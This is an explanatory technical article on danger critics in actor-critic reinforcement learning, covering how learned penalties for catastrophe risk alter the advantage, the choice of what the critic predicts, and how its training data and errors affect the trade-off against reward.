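# Danger Critics in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning: How a Learned Penalty Steers the Policy and What It Costs in Reward

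## Actor-critic learning and where danger comes in

A danger critic is a neural network that predicts how likely a learning agent is to run into serious harm, and this prediction is used to make the agent's risky actions less probable. Researchers add it to actor-critic reinforcement learning methods, in which one network, the actor, holds the agent's policy and another, here called the reward critic, predicts how much reward the agent will collect. The danger critic is also called a safety critic, risk critic, cost critic, fear model or punisher. It belongs to safe reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints, during learning, after deployment or both. The danger critic changes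 only the advantage in the ordinary actor-critic update.

### Reward, value and advantage

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, and receives a number, the reward $r_t$, along with the next state. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from step $t$ onwards with later rewards counting for less:

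$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return that the agent can expect from $s$ if it follows its policy. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ first and follows its policy from then on. The difference between them is the advantage:

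$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state. The advantages in any state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero, so even when every available action is terrible, the least terrible one has an advantage of zero or more.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the actor's parameters $\theta$ directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) traces to a 1992 paper by Williams. After each action, it moves $\theta$ along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t;\theta)\,R_t$. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction that makes the action more probable, and the return $R_t$ scales the step and sets its sign. This works on average but is noisy. If all returns are positive, every action the agent tries gets pushed upwards, and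 good actions become more probable relative to the others only because their pushes are larger.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline that depends only on the state, usually an estimate of $V(s_t)$. This reduces the noise considerably without changing the average update, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the log-probability gradients average to zero under the policy. The difference $R_t - V(s_t)$ is an estimate of the advantage. The policy is called the actor, and the learned baseline is called the critic.

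### One update, step by step

Mnih and colleagues' best-performing method, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), uses this scheme. Many copies of the agent run in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and each changes a shared set of parameters whenever it has an update ready. A2C, the synchronous version, waits for every copy to finish its stretch of experience and then averages over all of them. Apart from the averaging, both methods calculate updates the same way. OpenAI reported that its A2C implementation performed better than its asynchronous ones, and that it had seen no evidence that the noise added by asynchrony helps. The 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues won the Test of Time Award at ICML, a machine learning conference, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

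The agent first runs its current policy for a few steps. In the Atari experiments of Mnih and colleagues, each of 16 parallel copies of the agent took five actions between updates, or fewer if the episode ended.

Five rewards are not a full return, so the method fills in the rest with the critic's own estimate of the last state reached, a practice known as bootstrapping. It starts with $R = V(s_{\text{last}})$, or with $R = 0$ if the episode has ended, and works backwards through the segment with

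$$R \leftarrow r_i + \gamma R$$

so that the last state gets a target built on one real reward and the first state a target built on five. Suppose the agent earns nothing for four steps and 1 on the fifth, and the critic puts the state after that at 2.0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target for the last of the five states is $1 + 0.99 \times 2.0 = 2.98$, and four more rounds of discounting bring the target for the first state to about 2.86.

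The advantage estimate for each step is the target minus the critic's prediction, $\hat A_i = R_i - V(s_i)$. If the critic predicted 2.5 for the first state, the action taken there gets an advantage of about 0.36, which means it turned out better than expected.

Both networks then learn from the same gap. The critic takes a gradient step that shrinks the squared error $(R_i - V(s_i))^2$, with the target held fixed. The actor moves along $\hat A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i|s_i;\theta)$, which raises the probability of the action if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The advantage only scales this step, and no gradient flows through it into the critic. The published pseudocode accumulates both gradients over the whole segment before updating either network. In practice, the actor and critic are often a single network with shared layers and separate outputs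 for policy and value.

Finally the actor's update gets an entropy term. The entropy $H(\pi(s))$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. For two actions it is largest at fifty-fifty and falls to zero when the policy always picks the same one. Rewarding it keeps the agent from settling too early on a mediocre habit. The actor's full update is then

$$\hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i|s_i;\theta) + \beta\, \nabla_\theta H(\pi(s_i;\theta))$$

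with $\beta = 0.01$ in the Atari experiments. The bonus makes no distinction between harmless variety and dangerous variety: it pushes probability back towards any action that the policy has nearly abandoned, a plunge off a ledge included.

After each update, A2C discards the segment and collects a new one with the updated policy. An event that occurs in one segment out of a thousand therefore directly affects about one update in a thousand. An event more than five steps ahead affects the current action only through the critic's estimates, and its effect takes many updates to propagate back to earlier states.

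### Catastrophe, danger state and cost

This procedure distinguishes a robot that broke from one that was slow only by the reward each collected. García and Fernández point out that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare but large negative outcomes. Expected reward is an average, so it can be excellent even for a policy that sometimes leads to disaster.

A catastrophe is an event that the agent must avoid and that an observer or sensor can recognise once it has happened. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) use the term "catastrophe states" for states that, based on prior knowledge of the task, an optimal policy should rarely or never visit. In their game experiments, they treat every lost life as a catastrophe.

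Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which the agent can reach a catastrophe in fewer than some fixed number of steps. They point out that if any state could follow any other, every state would be a danger state and the term would be meaningless. Physical environments limit what can happen next, so a parked car will not be underwater a second later. Still, this definition includes some states that are fairly safe. A driver on a mountain road is within a second or two of the ravine for the whole trip but will almost certainly not go into it. A stricter definition, more useful for a penalty, includes only states from which a catastrophe is *likely* within a few steps.

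Cost is a per-step signal of harm, kept separate from the reward. In the simplest case, it is 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 at every other step. If a catastrophe ends the episode and there is no discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of a catastrophe. With discounting, it is somewhat lower because later catastrophes count for less. Costs can also vary with the severity of the harm or accumulate over an episode, and then the expected total is no longer a probability.

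### The constrained problem

With reward and cost kept apart, one can ask for as much reward as possible within a limit on harm. The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, which *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) credits to Kallenberg (1983), Ross (1985) and Altman (1999). With a single cost, as in *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023), the problem reads

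$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected discounted return in reward, $J_c$ is the same thing computed with cost in place of reward, and $d$ is the danger budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) allows for several costs, each with a limit of its own. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the same basic objective and gives cost a separate discount factor, so that the agent can look further ahead for harm than for reward, or less far.

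Every quantity of the previous pages has a twin on the cost side. Replace reward by cost in the definitions and the result is a cost value $V_c$, a cost action value $Q_c$, and a cost advantage

$$A_c(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) - V_c(s)$$

which is the danger advantage: how much more dangerous an action is than the policy's average in that state.

The budget guarantees less than it may seem to. It limits an average, so a policy that meets a budget of 0.02 catastrophes per episode can still have one about every fifty episodes. It also applies only to the policy that solves the problem, so an agent can cause any number of catastrophes while it learns, which are called training-time violations. The formalism also doesn't specify how to choose the budget $d$. The experiments in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) set it at half the cost that an unconstrained agent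 accumulated in the same environment, which is sensible for comparing algorithms but not for setting a safety standard.

For example, an agent at a fork can take a short route or a long one. A fall on either route is a catastrophe, with cost 1.

| Route | Expected task return | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Long | 0.7 | 0.02 |

Both returns already account for the task reward lost in falls. The short route's 1.0, for example, is an average over all trips, including the failed ones. An agent with only a reward critic will therefore learn to favour the short route, which is the correct choice if reward is the only criterion. A danger budget of 0.05 rules out always taking the short route but permits always taking the long one, and no policy at this fork can meet a budget below 0.02. The example is deliberately less favourable than the setting of Lipton and colleagues,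 who assume that the optimal policy rarely or never enters danger states. Here the choice that maximises reward ends in a fall one time in five, so reducing danger means giving up some reward.

García and Fernández list the constrained criterion separately from a weighted sum of return and risk, in which a single parameter sets how much the agent should care about the risk. In practice the two run together. According to *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, the most common approach to the constrained problem is to learn a scaling factor for cost relative to reward while the policy itself is learning. That factor is the penalty weight $\lambda$, and the idea of a danger critic that steers the actor then fits in one line:

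$$A(s,a) \;\longrightarrow\; A(s,a) - \lambda\, D(s,a)$$

Here $D$ is a danger term from the danger critic, such as the danger advantage. The rest of the A2C update can stay the same. At the fork, falls already reduce the task reward, and the penalty deliberately counts them again because a fall matters beyond that lost reward.

### Why not simply punish the catastrophe?

One objection is that this doesn't require a second network. The environment could give a reward of $-100$ at each catastrophe, and the reward critic would learn to predict it like any other reward.

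The objection is correct in principle. If $\lambda$ is fixed and reward and cost share a discount factor, a single critic that learns perfectly from $r - \lambda c$ arrives at the value $V - \lambda V_c$ and hence the advantage $A - \lambda A_c$, exactly what two separate critics would give. The case for a separate network therefore has to rest on the problems caused by imperfect learning.

Lipton and colleagues argue that agents repeat catastrophes because they forget them. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), agents that learn action values with a neural network and mostly take the action with the highest value. A DQN learns from a buffer of recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing examples of it, the old examples drop out of the buffer, and the training data no longer keeps the values of the dangerous actions low. The policy drifts back, the catastrophe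 happens again, and the agent has to relearn how to avoid it. A larger penalty does not help, because it drops out of the buffer along with the examples. Keeping all past experience and sampling from it evenly only delays the problem, because the catastrophes become a vanishing fraction of the data. An agent that stores its values in a table avoids the problem because each entry stays the same until the agent visits that state again, whereas every update to a neural network can change all its predictions. Lipton and colleagues saw the cycle even in a toy problem with one state variable and two actions, where a DQN kept revisiting catastrophic states for as long as it kept learning.

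Their answer was a separate fear model with its own store of danger states, which it never discards. Keeping them all is practical because catastrophes are rare. The DQN learns its values from a target reduced by $\lambda$ times the model's output. That design has no actor, so the experiments are not direct evidence about A2C. But A2C discards its data after every update, while a DQN keeps a buffer, so A2C is probably at least as prone to forgetting.

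A separate danger critic also has practical advantages. Suppose an action leads to catastrophe one time in a hundred, with a reward of $-100$. The average effect on the return is $-1$, but the standard deviation is nearly 10, and the actor gets, on average, ninety-nine updates with no sign of danger for each one with a very large penalty. A danger critic that has learned the probability 0.01 subtracts 1 every time, which has the same average effect without that variation. Separate critics also let the designer measure the cost against a budget and change $\lambda$ during training without invalidating what either critic has learned. A single critic of $r - \lambda c$ has to relearn its values after each change.

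## What the danger critic predicts

The danger term $D$ in the penalised advantage can be any number that rises with the risk of harm, and researchers have trained danger critics to predict several different ones. The choice matters because only differences in $D$ change the agent's behaviour. If every state gets the same high score, the penalty favours no action over another. If the score rises only once a crash is unavoidable, the penalty falls on actions taken too late to prevent it.

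### Catastrophe within a fixed number of steps

The fear model from the previous section has the simplest target. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) trained it as a binary classifier that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within $k$ steps of a given state. They call $k$ the fear radius.

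The labels come from hindsight. When a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm looks back along the episode, adds the last $k$ states to a list of danger states and adds everything before them to a list of safe states. If the episode lasted fewer than $k$ steps, all its states go on the danger list. The label $y$ is 1 for danger states and 0 for safe ones, and the usual loss for such a classifier, with output $d(s)$, is

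$$L = -y \log d(s) - (1-y)\log\big(1-d(s)\big)$$

This loss is smallest for a given state when $d(s)$ equals the fraction of that state's training examples that came from the danger list. A state one step before the catastrophe gets the same label as a state $k$ steps before it, so a well-trained classifier gives intermediate scores only to states that appear on both lists or closely resemble states that do. Even then, the score overstates the true frequency because each training batch contains equal numbers of danger and safe states.

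The choice of radius made a large difference in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Lipton and colleagues began with a fairly short radius, and results varied between runs. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late for the agent to correct its course. In the more successful runs, the output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which separated mildly dangerous states from those where a fall was imminent. The researchers suspected that these graded warnings gave the agent more to learn from, so they lengthened the radius to 20 to make more states ambiguous. A state fifteen moves before a fall can look much like one from the middle of a long, successful run, so such states can end up on either list.

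The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing runs that had already turned out well or badly. A better agent visits different states, which changes the training data, so the graded output could partly result from the agent's success.

A long radius can put every state on the danger list. This happened early in Cart-Pole training, when every episode ended in fewer than 20 moves, and the fear model diverged. Lipton and colleagues worked around this by gradually raising the penalty weight from zero over the first million steps. They used a radius of 5 in their toy problem, where a player on a hill with a drop at the edge needs only a few steps' notice to turn back. The right radius therefore depends on how long the agent needs to escape, which the designer has to guess or find by trial.

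The score also averages over many past policies, because the fear model trains on experience from the whole training period. A ledge that the agent often fell from early in training can keep a high score long after the agent has learned to walk along it safely.

### The discounted probability of catastrophe

Instead of cutting off at a fixed radius, the score can fade with distance. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a critic of this kind, following *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020). It scores a state and an action together:

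$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the simple cost of 1 or 0, and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor. At a catastrophe, the factor $1-c_t$ removes the future term, so the value is exactly 1. At any other state, the value is $\gamma_c$ times the average value one step later. That average covers the possible next states and the actions the current policy might take there, so the estimate is meant to follow the policy as it changes.

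The critic learns by shrinking the squared gap between the two sides of the equation:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q(s_t,a_t) - \big[c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s_{t+1},a)\big]\Big)^2$$

This is the same bootstrapping that the reward critic uses. Thananjeyan and colleagues calculate the target in square brackets with a slowly changing copy of the network and pass the output through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. They also train two critics and use the higher estimate, which biases errors towards overestimating danger.

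Each update needs only a single step of experience, so the critic can learn before an episode ends. However, information about a catastrophe spreads to earlier states as slowly as it does in the reward critic, whereas the fear model labels all $k$ states at once.

The discount factor now does the job of the fear radius. If a catastrophe is certain and $n$ steps away, the score is $\gamma_c^n$:

| Steps until a certain catastrophe | $\gamma_c = 0.6$ | $\gamma_c = 0.9$ | $\gamma_c = 0.99$ |
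|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

With a discount factor of 0.6, the score ten steps before a certain catastrophe is close to zero. An agent that needs ten steps to brake would be in the same position as the unsuccessful Cart-Pole agents. The score also combines how likely a catastrophe is with how soon it will come, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 0.35 could mean certain disaster in ten steps or a 39 percent chance of disaster at the next step.

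Raising the critic's discount factor, $\gamma_c$, gives earlier warnings, but setting it too high makes safe states hard to tell from unsafe ones. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic's output in navigation tasks and found that a higher $\gamma_c$ made the danger score rise more gradually near obstacles. When they set $\gamma_c$ too high, high danger scores spread across the whole map.

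Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe at every step. At $\gamma_c = 0.9$, an ordinary state scores about 0.08, while a state five steps from certain catastrophe scores 0.59, about seven times as much. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, the scores are 0.50 and 0.95. At $\gamma_c = 1$, the score is a true probability of catastrophe. Both states then score 1 because the agent is certain to fail eventually, so the score is useless for steering the policy.

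### Total cost when the episode continues

Many harms don't end the episode. In the experiments of Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, a simulated robot crosses a flat map to reach a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazardous area. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and the limit on expected cost is 15. The natural target here is the expected sum of future costs, the cost action value $Q_c$ defined earlier, which satisfies

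$$Q_c(s_t,a_t) = c_t + \gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

and learns from a squared error in the same way.

This recursion differs from the previous one only in omitting the factor $1-c_t$, but that changes how the agent should behave once harm has begun. Under the previous recursion, a robot inside a hazard scores 1 whatever it does next, so leaving does not lower its score. Here, each further step in the hazard adds to the score, which can therefore exceed 1, the upper limit of a sigmoid output.

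An expected sum of costs gives little information about how the harm is distributed. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put for neither, and the cost limit for the episode is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected total cost of 1.8, which is within the limit. But it moves at both steps with probability 0.81, for a total cost of 2, so it breaks the limit in about four episodes out of five. The probability that it causes any harm at all is 0.99.

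People usually set cost limits on the undiscounted total for an episode, but the critic predicts a discounted sum. A total of 15 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted sum of only about 1.5 at $\gamma_c = 0.99$, so comparing the critic's output with 15 would make the limit ten times too loose.

### Shortfalls in reward

All of these targets need a separate signal of harm. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, derived danger from the reward alone. If $B$ is the return that the agent actually collects from state $s$, and $J(s)$ is the return it expects there, the risk of the state is

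$$R(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(B - J(s))\big]$$

The designer can choose almost any function $f$. Di Castro and colleagues tested three that ignore returns above the expectation and map a shortfall to its square, absolute size or square root.

The critic learns from completed stretches of experience. A buffer stores the last $\tau$ rewards. Once it is full, the algorithm adds them up with discounting to get $B$, subtracts the reward critic's estimate of $J(s)$, and applies $f$. The result is one sample of the risk, and the risk critic $\hat R$ takes a step to reduce a loss on the difference between its prediction and this sample:

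$$L\Big(\hat R(s) - f\big(B - \hat J(s)\big)\Big)$$

With a squared loss, the prediction settles at the average of the samples. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses observed outcomes instead of the critic's own predictions for later states. Learning this way is slower, because the algorithm must wait $\tau$ steps for each sample and a single stretch of rewards can be far from the average.

Di Castro and colleagues accepted this because bootstrapping doesn't work for most choices of $f$. An expected return can be bootstrapped because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the critic only needs the average return from the next state. This generally fails when $f$ is nonlinear. The square root is an example, applied here to shortfalls from a fixed reference to keep the arithmetic simple. From one state the shortfall is always 1. From another it is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise.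 The average square root is 1 in both cases, so the critic stores the same number for both states. If the step leading to either state adds 5 to the shortfall, the average square root becomes 2.45 for the first and 2.62 for the second, and the critic can't calculate either figure from the stored 1. The square is an exception. Because $(x+5)^2 = x^2 + 10x + 25$, a critic that stores the averages of $x$ and $x^2$ can calculate the new average.

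But the square is a poor measure of danger in some tasks. Di Castro and colleagues use the example of a gambler who is equally likely to win or lose a dollar on each bet and must stop when broke. Over the next ten bets, a gambler with one dollar has about a 75 percent chance of going broke, but the variance of the winnings is only about 4.2 because the game often ends early. A gambler with eleven dollars cannot go broke in ten bets, yet the variance is 10, so penalising variance would push the agent towards ruin. Di Castro and colleagues instead simulated the game, recorded how the probability of ruin varied with $B - J$, and fitted a bell-shaped $f$ to the results.

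The gambler example shows a more general weakness in measuring risk against a state's own expected return. If disaster is certain from some state, $J(s)$ already includes it, so the return never falls short and a one-sided $f$ gives the state a risk of zero. Di Castro and colleagues also tried replacing $J(s)$ with an average over all the states the policy visits. They did this to avoid training a value network, but it should also help here, since the return from such a state is well below the overall average.

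### The worst cases

If a critic learns the whole distribution of future cost, the designer can decide afterwards which part of it to penalise. Yang and colleagues approximate the distribution with a bell curve, which needs only a mean and a variance. One network learns the mean $Q_c$ with the recursion for total cost. Another learns the variance $V$, which can be bootstrapped for the reason just given:

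$$V(s_t,a_t) = c_t^2 + 2\gamma_c c_t\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c'] + \gamma_c^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V' + (Q_c')^2\big] - Q_c(s_t,a_t)^2$$

where a prime marks the value at the next step. The loss measures the distance between the predicted bell curve and the target one, which for a single cost comes to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

The danger score is then the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk:

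$$\Gamma_\alpha = Q_c + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V}$$

with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For the worst tenth, the factor in front of the standard deviation is about 1.75. An action with a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 8 therefore scores about 24 and breaks a limit of 15, although its average cost is acceptable.

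Yang and colleagues built this critic into soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that reuses stored experience. They compared it with plain SAC and with SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty weight automatically but predicts only the expected cost. After training, they ran each method 300 times on a map with fixed hazards:

| Agent | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth | Return |
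|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no danger critic | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit of 15 on average, but its worst thirty runs accounted for almost all of its cost. Its worst tenth of runs was worse than that of the agent with no danger critic. Only WCSAC with $\alpha = 0.1$ kept the worst tenth under 15, and it had the lowest return of the five methods. Each method had only three trained agents, so one bad agent could account for all of SAC-Lagrangian's worst runs.

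The bell curve is also a questionable fit for costs like these. If 30 runs in 300 each have a cost of about 142 and the rest have almost none, the formula puts the average of the worst tenth at about 89 instead of 142, so the critic would underestimate the cases it is supposed to catch.

The critic in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) uses quantile regression to predict several points of the cost distribution without assuming its shape. One such point is the cost that 90 percent of outcomes stay below. The loss for that point weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up until only a tenth of outcomes exceed it.

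Moghimi and Ávila Pires penalise only the expected cost above the budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, C - b)]$, where $C$ is the total cost of the episode and $b$ is the budget. The right action under this penalty depends on how much cost the agent has already incurred. Suppose the budget is 25 and the remaining cost is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4, 10 or 14. If the agent has incurred a cost of 5, it cannot exceed the budget and the penalty is zero. If it has incurred 20, the expected excess is 2.8. They therefore add the running total of the cost to the state that both networks receive.

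Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested this on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, with a cost budget of 25. Their agent exceeded the budget in 9 percent of episodes, compared with 36 percent for a variant that constrained only the mean, and its return was only slightly lower, at 33.3 against 34.0. Both agents had trained on a range of budgets at once. When training used only the budget of 25, penalising the excess cut violations from 33 percent to under 1 percent, but return fell further, from 36.8 to 30.1. In both comparisons, the more cautious agent also had a much lower average cost, so the drop in violations didn't come only from reducing cost in the most costly episodes.

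### Scoring states or scoring actions

The fear model and the Monte Carlo risk critic score states, while the other critics in this section score an action in a state. At the fork from the previous section, an action critic gives the short route 0.20 and the long one 0.02. A state critic gives the fork a single score, 0.11 if the agent takes each route half the time. Subtracting that score from the advantages of both routes doesn't change the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't.

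A state critic can still steer the agent if it scores the state that the action leads to, as the fear model does. Similarly, A2C can estimate the danger advantage from the cost values of consecutive states, as $c_t + \gamma_c V_c(s_{t+1}) - V_c(s_t)$, which is close to how it already handles reward. This estimate is noisy because it uses only one sample of the next states the action might have led to.

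An action critic averages over those possibilities and can score an action before the agent tries it. Thananjeyan and colleagues considered a state critic because it is simpler, but preferred the action critic because it lets the agent replace an unsafe action before reaching an unsafe state.

The drawback is that the critic has to judge actions that hardly appear in its training data. Srinivasan and colleagues list this as an open problem for their own critic. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proposes training the critic to deliberately overestimate the probability of failure. Its errors are then more likely to be false alarms than missed dangers, but an agent that avoids every action the critic flags may never collect the data that would correct a false alarm.

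## Training data for the danger critic and its errors

A danger critic learns from the agent's own experience, which changes once the penalty starts to work. Suppose an agent crashes once in every ten episodes of 500 steps, and the five states before each crash count as danger states. About one state in 1,000 is then a danger state. If the penalty cuts crashes to one in 1,000 episodes, only about one state in 100,000 is. When training batches of 32 states are drawn uniformly from the agent's experience, the share that include a danger state falls from about one in 31 to about one in 3,100. A critic that scored every state zero would then be right 99.999 percent of the time.

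### A pool of danger states

A danger critic trained only on recent data can go through the same cycle of forgetting as a DQN. Once the policy is safe, the critic gets no new examples of danger, and its scores near the hazard can drift down. The penalty then shrinks, and the actor follows the reward back to the hazard until the next catastrophe.

The toy problem of Lipton and colleagues shows how strongly reward can draw a policy toward danger. The player's position on the hill is a number between 0 and 1, and each move shifts it by 0.01 plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so the best place to stand is just short of the drop. A DQN quickly learned to turn back in time, but after further training it moved right, toward the drop, from every position.

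The fear model's permanent list of danger states supplies half of every training batch, which interrupts this cycle. Even after a million steps without a fall, the scores near the drop stay high and the penalty stays in place. On the hill, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

Lipton and colleagues also tried a plain DQN that sampled catastrophic states more often than others, and it did no better than the ordinary one. They concluded that the agent seems to need the wider zone of danger states, but they give no figures for this comparison. Replaying catastrophes probably didn't help because it directly corrects only the value of the last step before each one, whereas the fear model has a label for every state within the fear radius.

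An A2C agent could use such a pool too. The actor has to learn from fresh data because its update is only correct for actions that the current policy chose. The danger critic is a separate predictor without this restriction, so it can train on stored states.

The drawback of balanced batches is that they inflate the scores, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the lists hold 1,000 danger states and 99,000 safe ones, and one particular state appears 10 times on the danger list and 90 times on the safe list. Its true danger frequency is 10 percent. A perfectly trained classifier would instead give it a score of

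$$\frac{10/1000}{10/1000 + 90/99000} \approx 0.92$$

If the agent then collects another 900,000 safe states elsewhere, the score rises to 0.99, although nothing about this state has changed. The designer can correct this by multiplying the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by the ratio of danger states to safe states in the lists. Lipton and colleagues use the raw output, so they have to account for the inflation when they choose the penalty weight.

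Old data can also mislead a critic that learns by bootstrapping. *Learning to be Safe* notes that if the data include the random policy from the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless actions followed it. The critic needs examples of failure, but also of what happens when a careful agent carries on from a risky position. The researchers therefore collected the critic's data with a policy that already rejected any action above a danger limit. During pre-training they favoured actions just below the limit, which reveal the most about where safety ends. They kept only a small store of recent episodes for the critic, which seemed to give better estimates of the failure probability. A small store makes the critic more likely to forget what it has learned, although sampling close to the limit should keep supplying some near-failures.

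### Before the first catastrophe

A pool of danger states is empty until something goes wrong. For this reason, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object to cost signals that are 1 for a dangerous action and 0 otherwise. Such a signal penalises the agent only after it has taken a dangerous action, and the agent must take many of them before the critic's estimates are useful.

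They also make the stronger claim that an agent of this kind can never settle on a policy with no violations, because without violations it would receive no penalty and would forget what it had learned about the danger. To support this, they trained three constrained methods on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with a cost limit of zero. All three kept violating the limit at a low rate. But these methods learn from fresh data rather than a pool, so the experiment doesn't show that a critic with a pool would fail in the same way. A pool should prevent this forgetting, although it can't provide a warning before the first harm.

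The remedy of Ma and colleagues, the safe set actor-critic, replaces the record of past harm with a formula that the designer writes in advance. For avoiding collisions, this safety index is

$$\phi(s) = \sigma + \ell_{\min}^{\,n} - \ell^{\,n} - \kappa\,\dot\ell$$

where $\ell$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot\ell$ is the rate at which that distance changes, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest safe distance, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $\kappa$ are positive constants. The index rises as the agent gets closer and also as it approaches faster. For example, let $\sigma = 0.2$, $n = \kappa = 1$ and $\ell_{\min} = 1$ metre. A robot standing still three metres from a wall has an index of −1.8. If it is driving at the wall at 2.5 metres per second, the index is 0.7, although it hasn't hit anything and is still outside the minimum distance.

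Each action must then satisfy

$$\phi(s_{t+1}) < \max\{\phi(s_t) - \eta,\ 0\}$$

At the next step, an index well above zero must have fallen by more than $\eta$, and one at or below zero must be below zero. For each action, the danger critic predicts the next index minus the upper limit set by this rule. Every step of experience provides an exact label for this difference, so the critic can learn without crashes or bootstrapping.

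Ma and colleagues show that a policy that obeys this rule never violates the constraint if it starts from a safe state. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that every state has an action that satisfies the rule. In four Safety Gym tasks, with five training runs each, their converged policies had no violations. A few violations occurred early in training, because a correct formula doesn't help until the policy has learned to respond to it. Total reward was lower than with the other methods, partly because some of those collected more reward by driving straight across hazards. In a simulated road junction, the violation rate remained about 0.5 percent, which the researchers attributed to other vehicles driving into the agent's stationary car.

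The index solves the cold start by relying on much more prior knowledge. The designer has to know what the hazard is, measure its distance and speed, and choose constants that always leave the agent a way out, whereas a fear model only requires the designer to recognise a catastrophe afterwards. This is reasonable for a car in traffic, but it's harder to write such a formula for a robot hand that might drop a cube.

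Another approach is to train the critic on failures that happen where they do no harm. In *Learning to be Safe*, a simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second where falls were acceptable. After 500,000 steps it moved on to a target of 0.4 metres per second, with the danger critic already trained. The paper suggests that the early data could also come from a simulator, a slow-moving robot, or records of car accidents. Its proof of safety assumes that this data covers every state and action the agent meets later, which is a strong assumption if the later task is faster or harder.

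A small amount of recorded data can help. In a task where a simulated car has to avoid traps, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* added 1,000 recorded steps to the data before training. All the methods tested then had fewer failures, and the conservative critic benefited most. However, the recorded steps were labeled unsafe whenever the car was inside a trap, while the ordinary signal reported a failure only once the car had spent enough steps in traps to use up a health counter. Some of the improvement may therefore come from earlier warnings rather than the additional data.

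### Missed dangers and false alarms

Once the critic starts learning, its errors affect which data it gets next. If it underestimates the danger of an action, the actor keeps taking that action until a catastrophe provides the example that corrects the error. If it overestimates the danger, the error can last much longer, because the actor avoids the action that would correct it.

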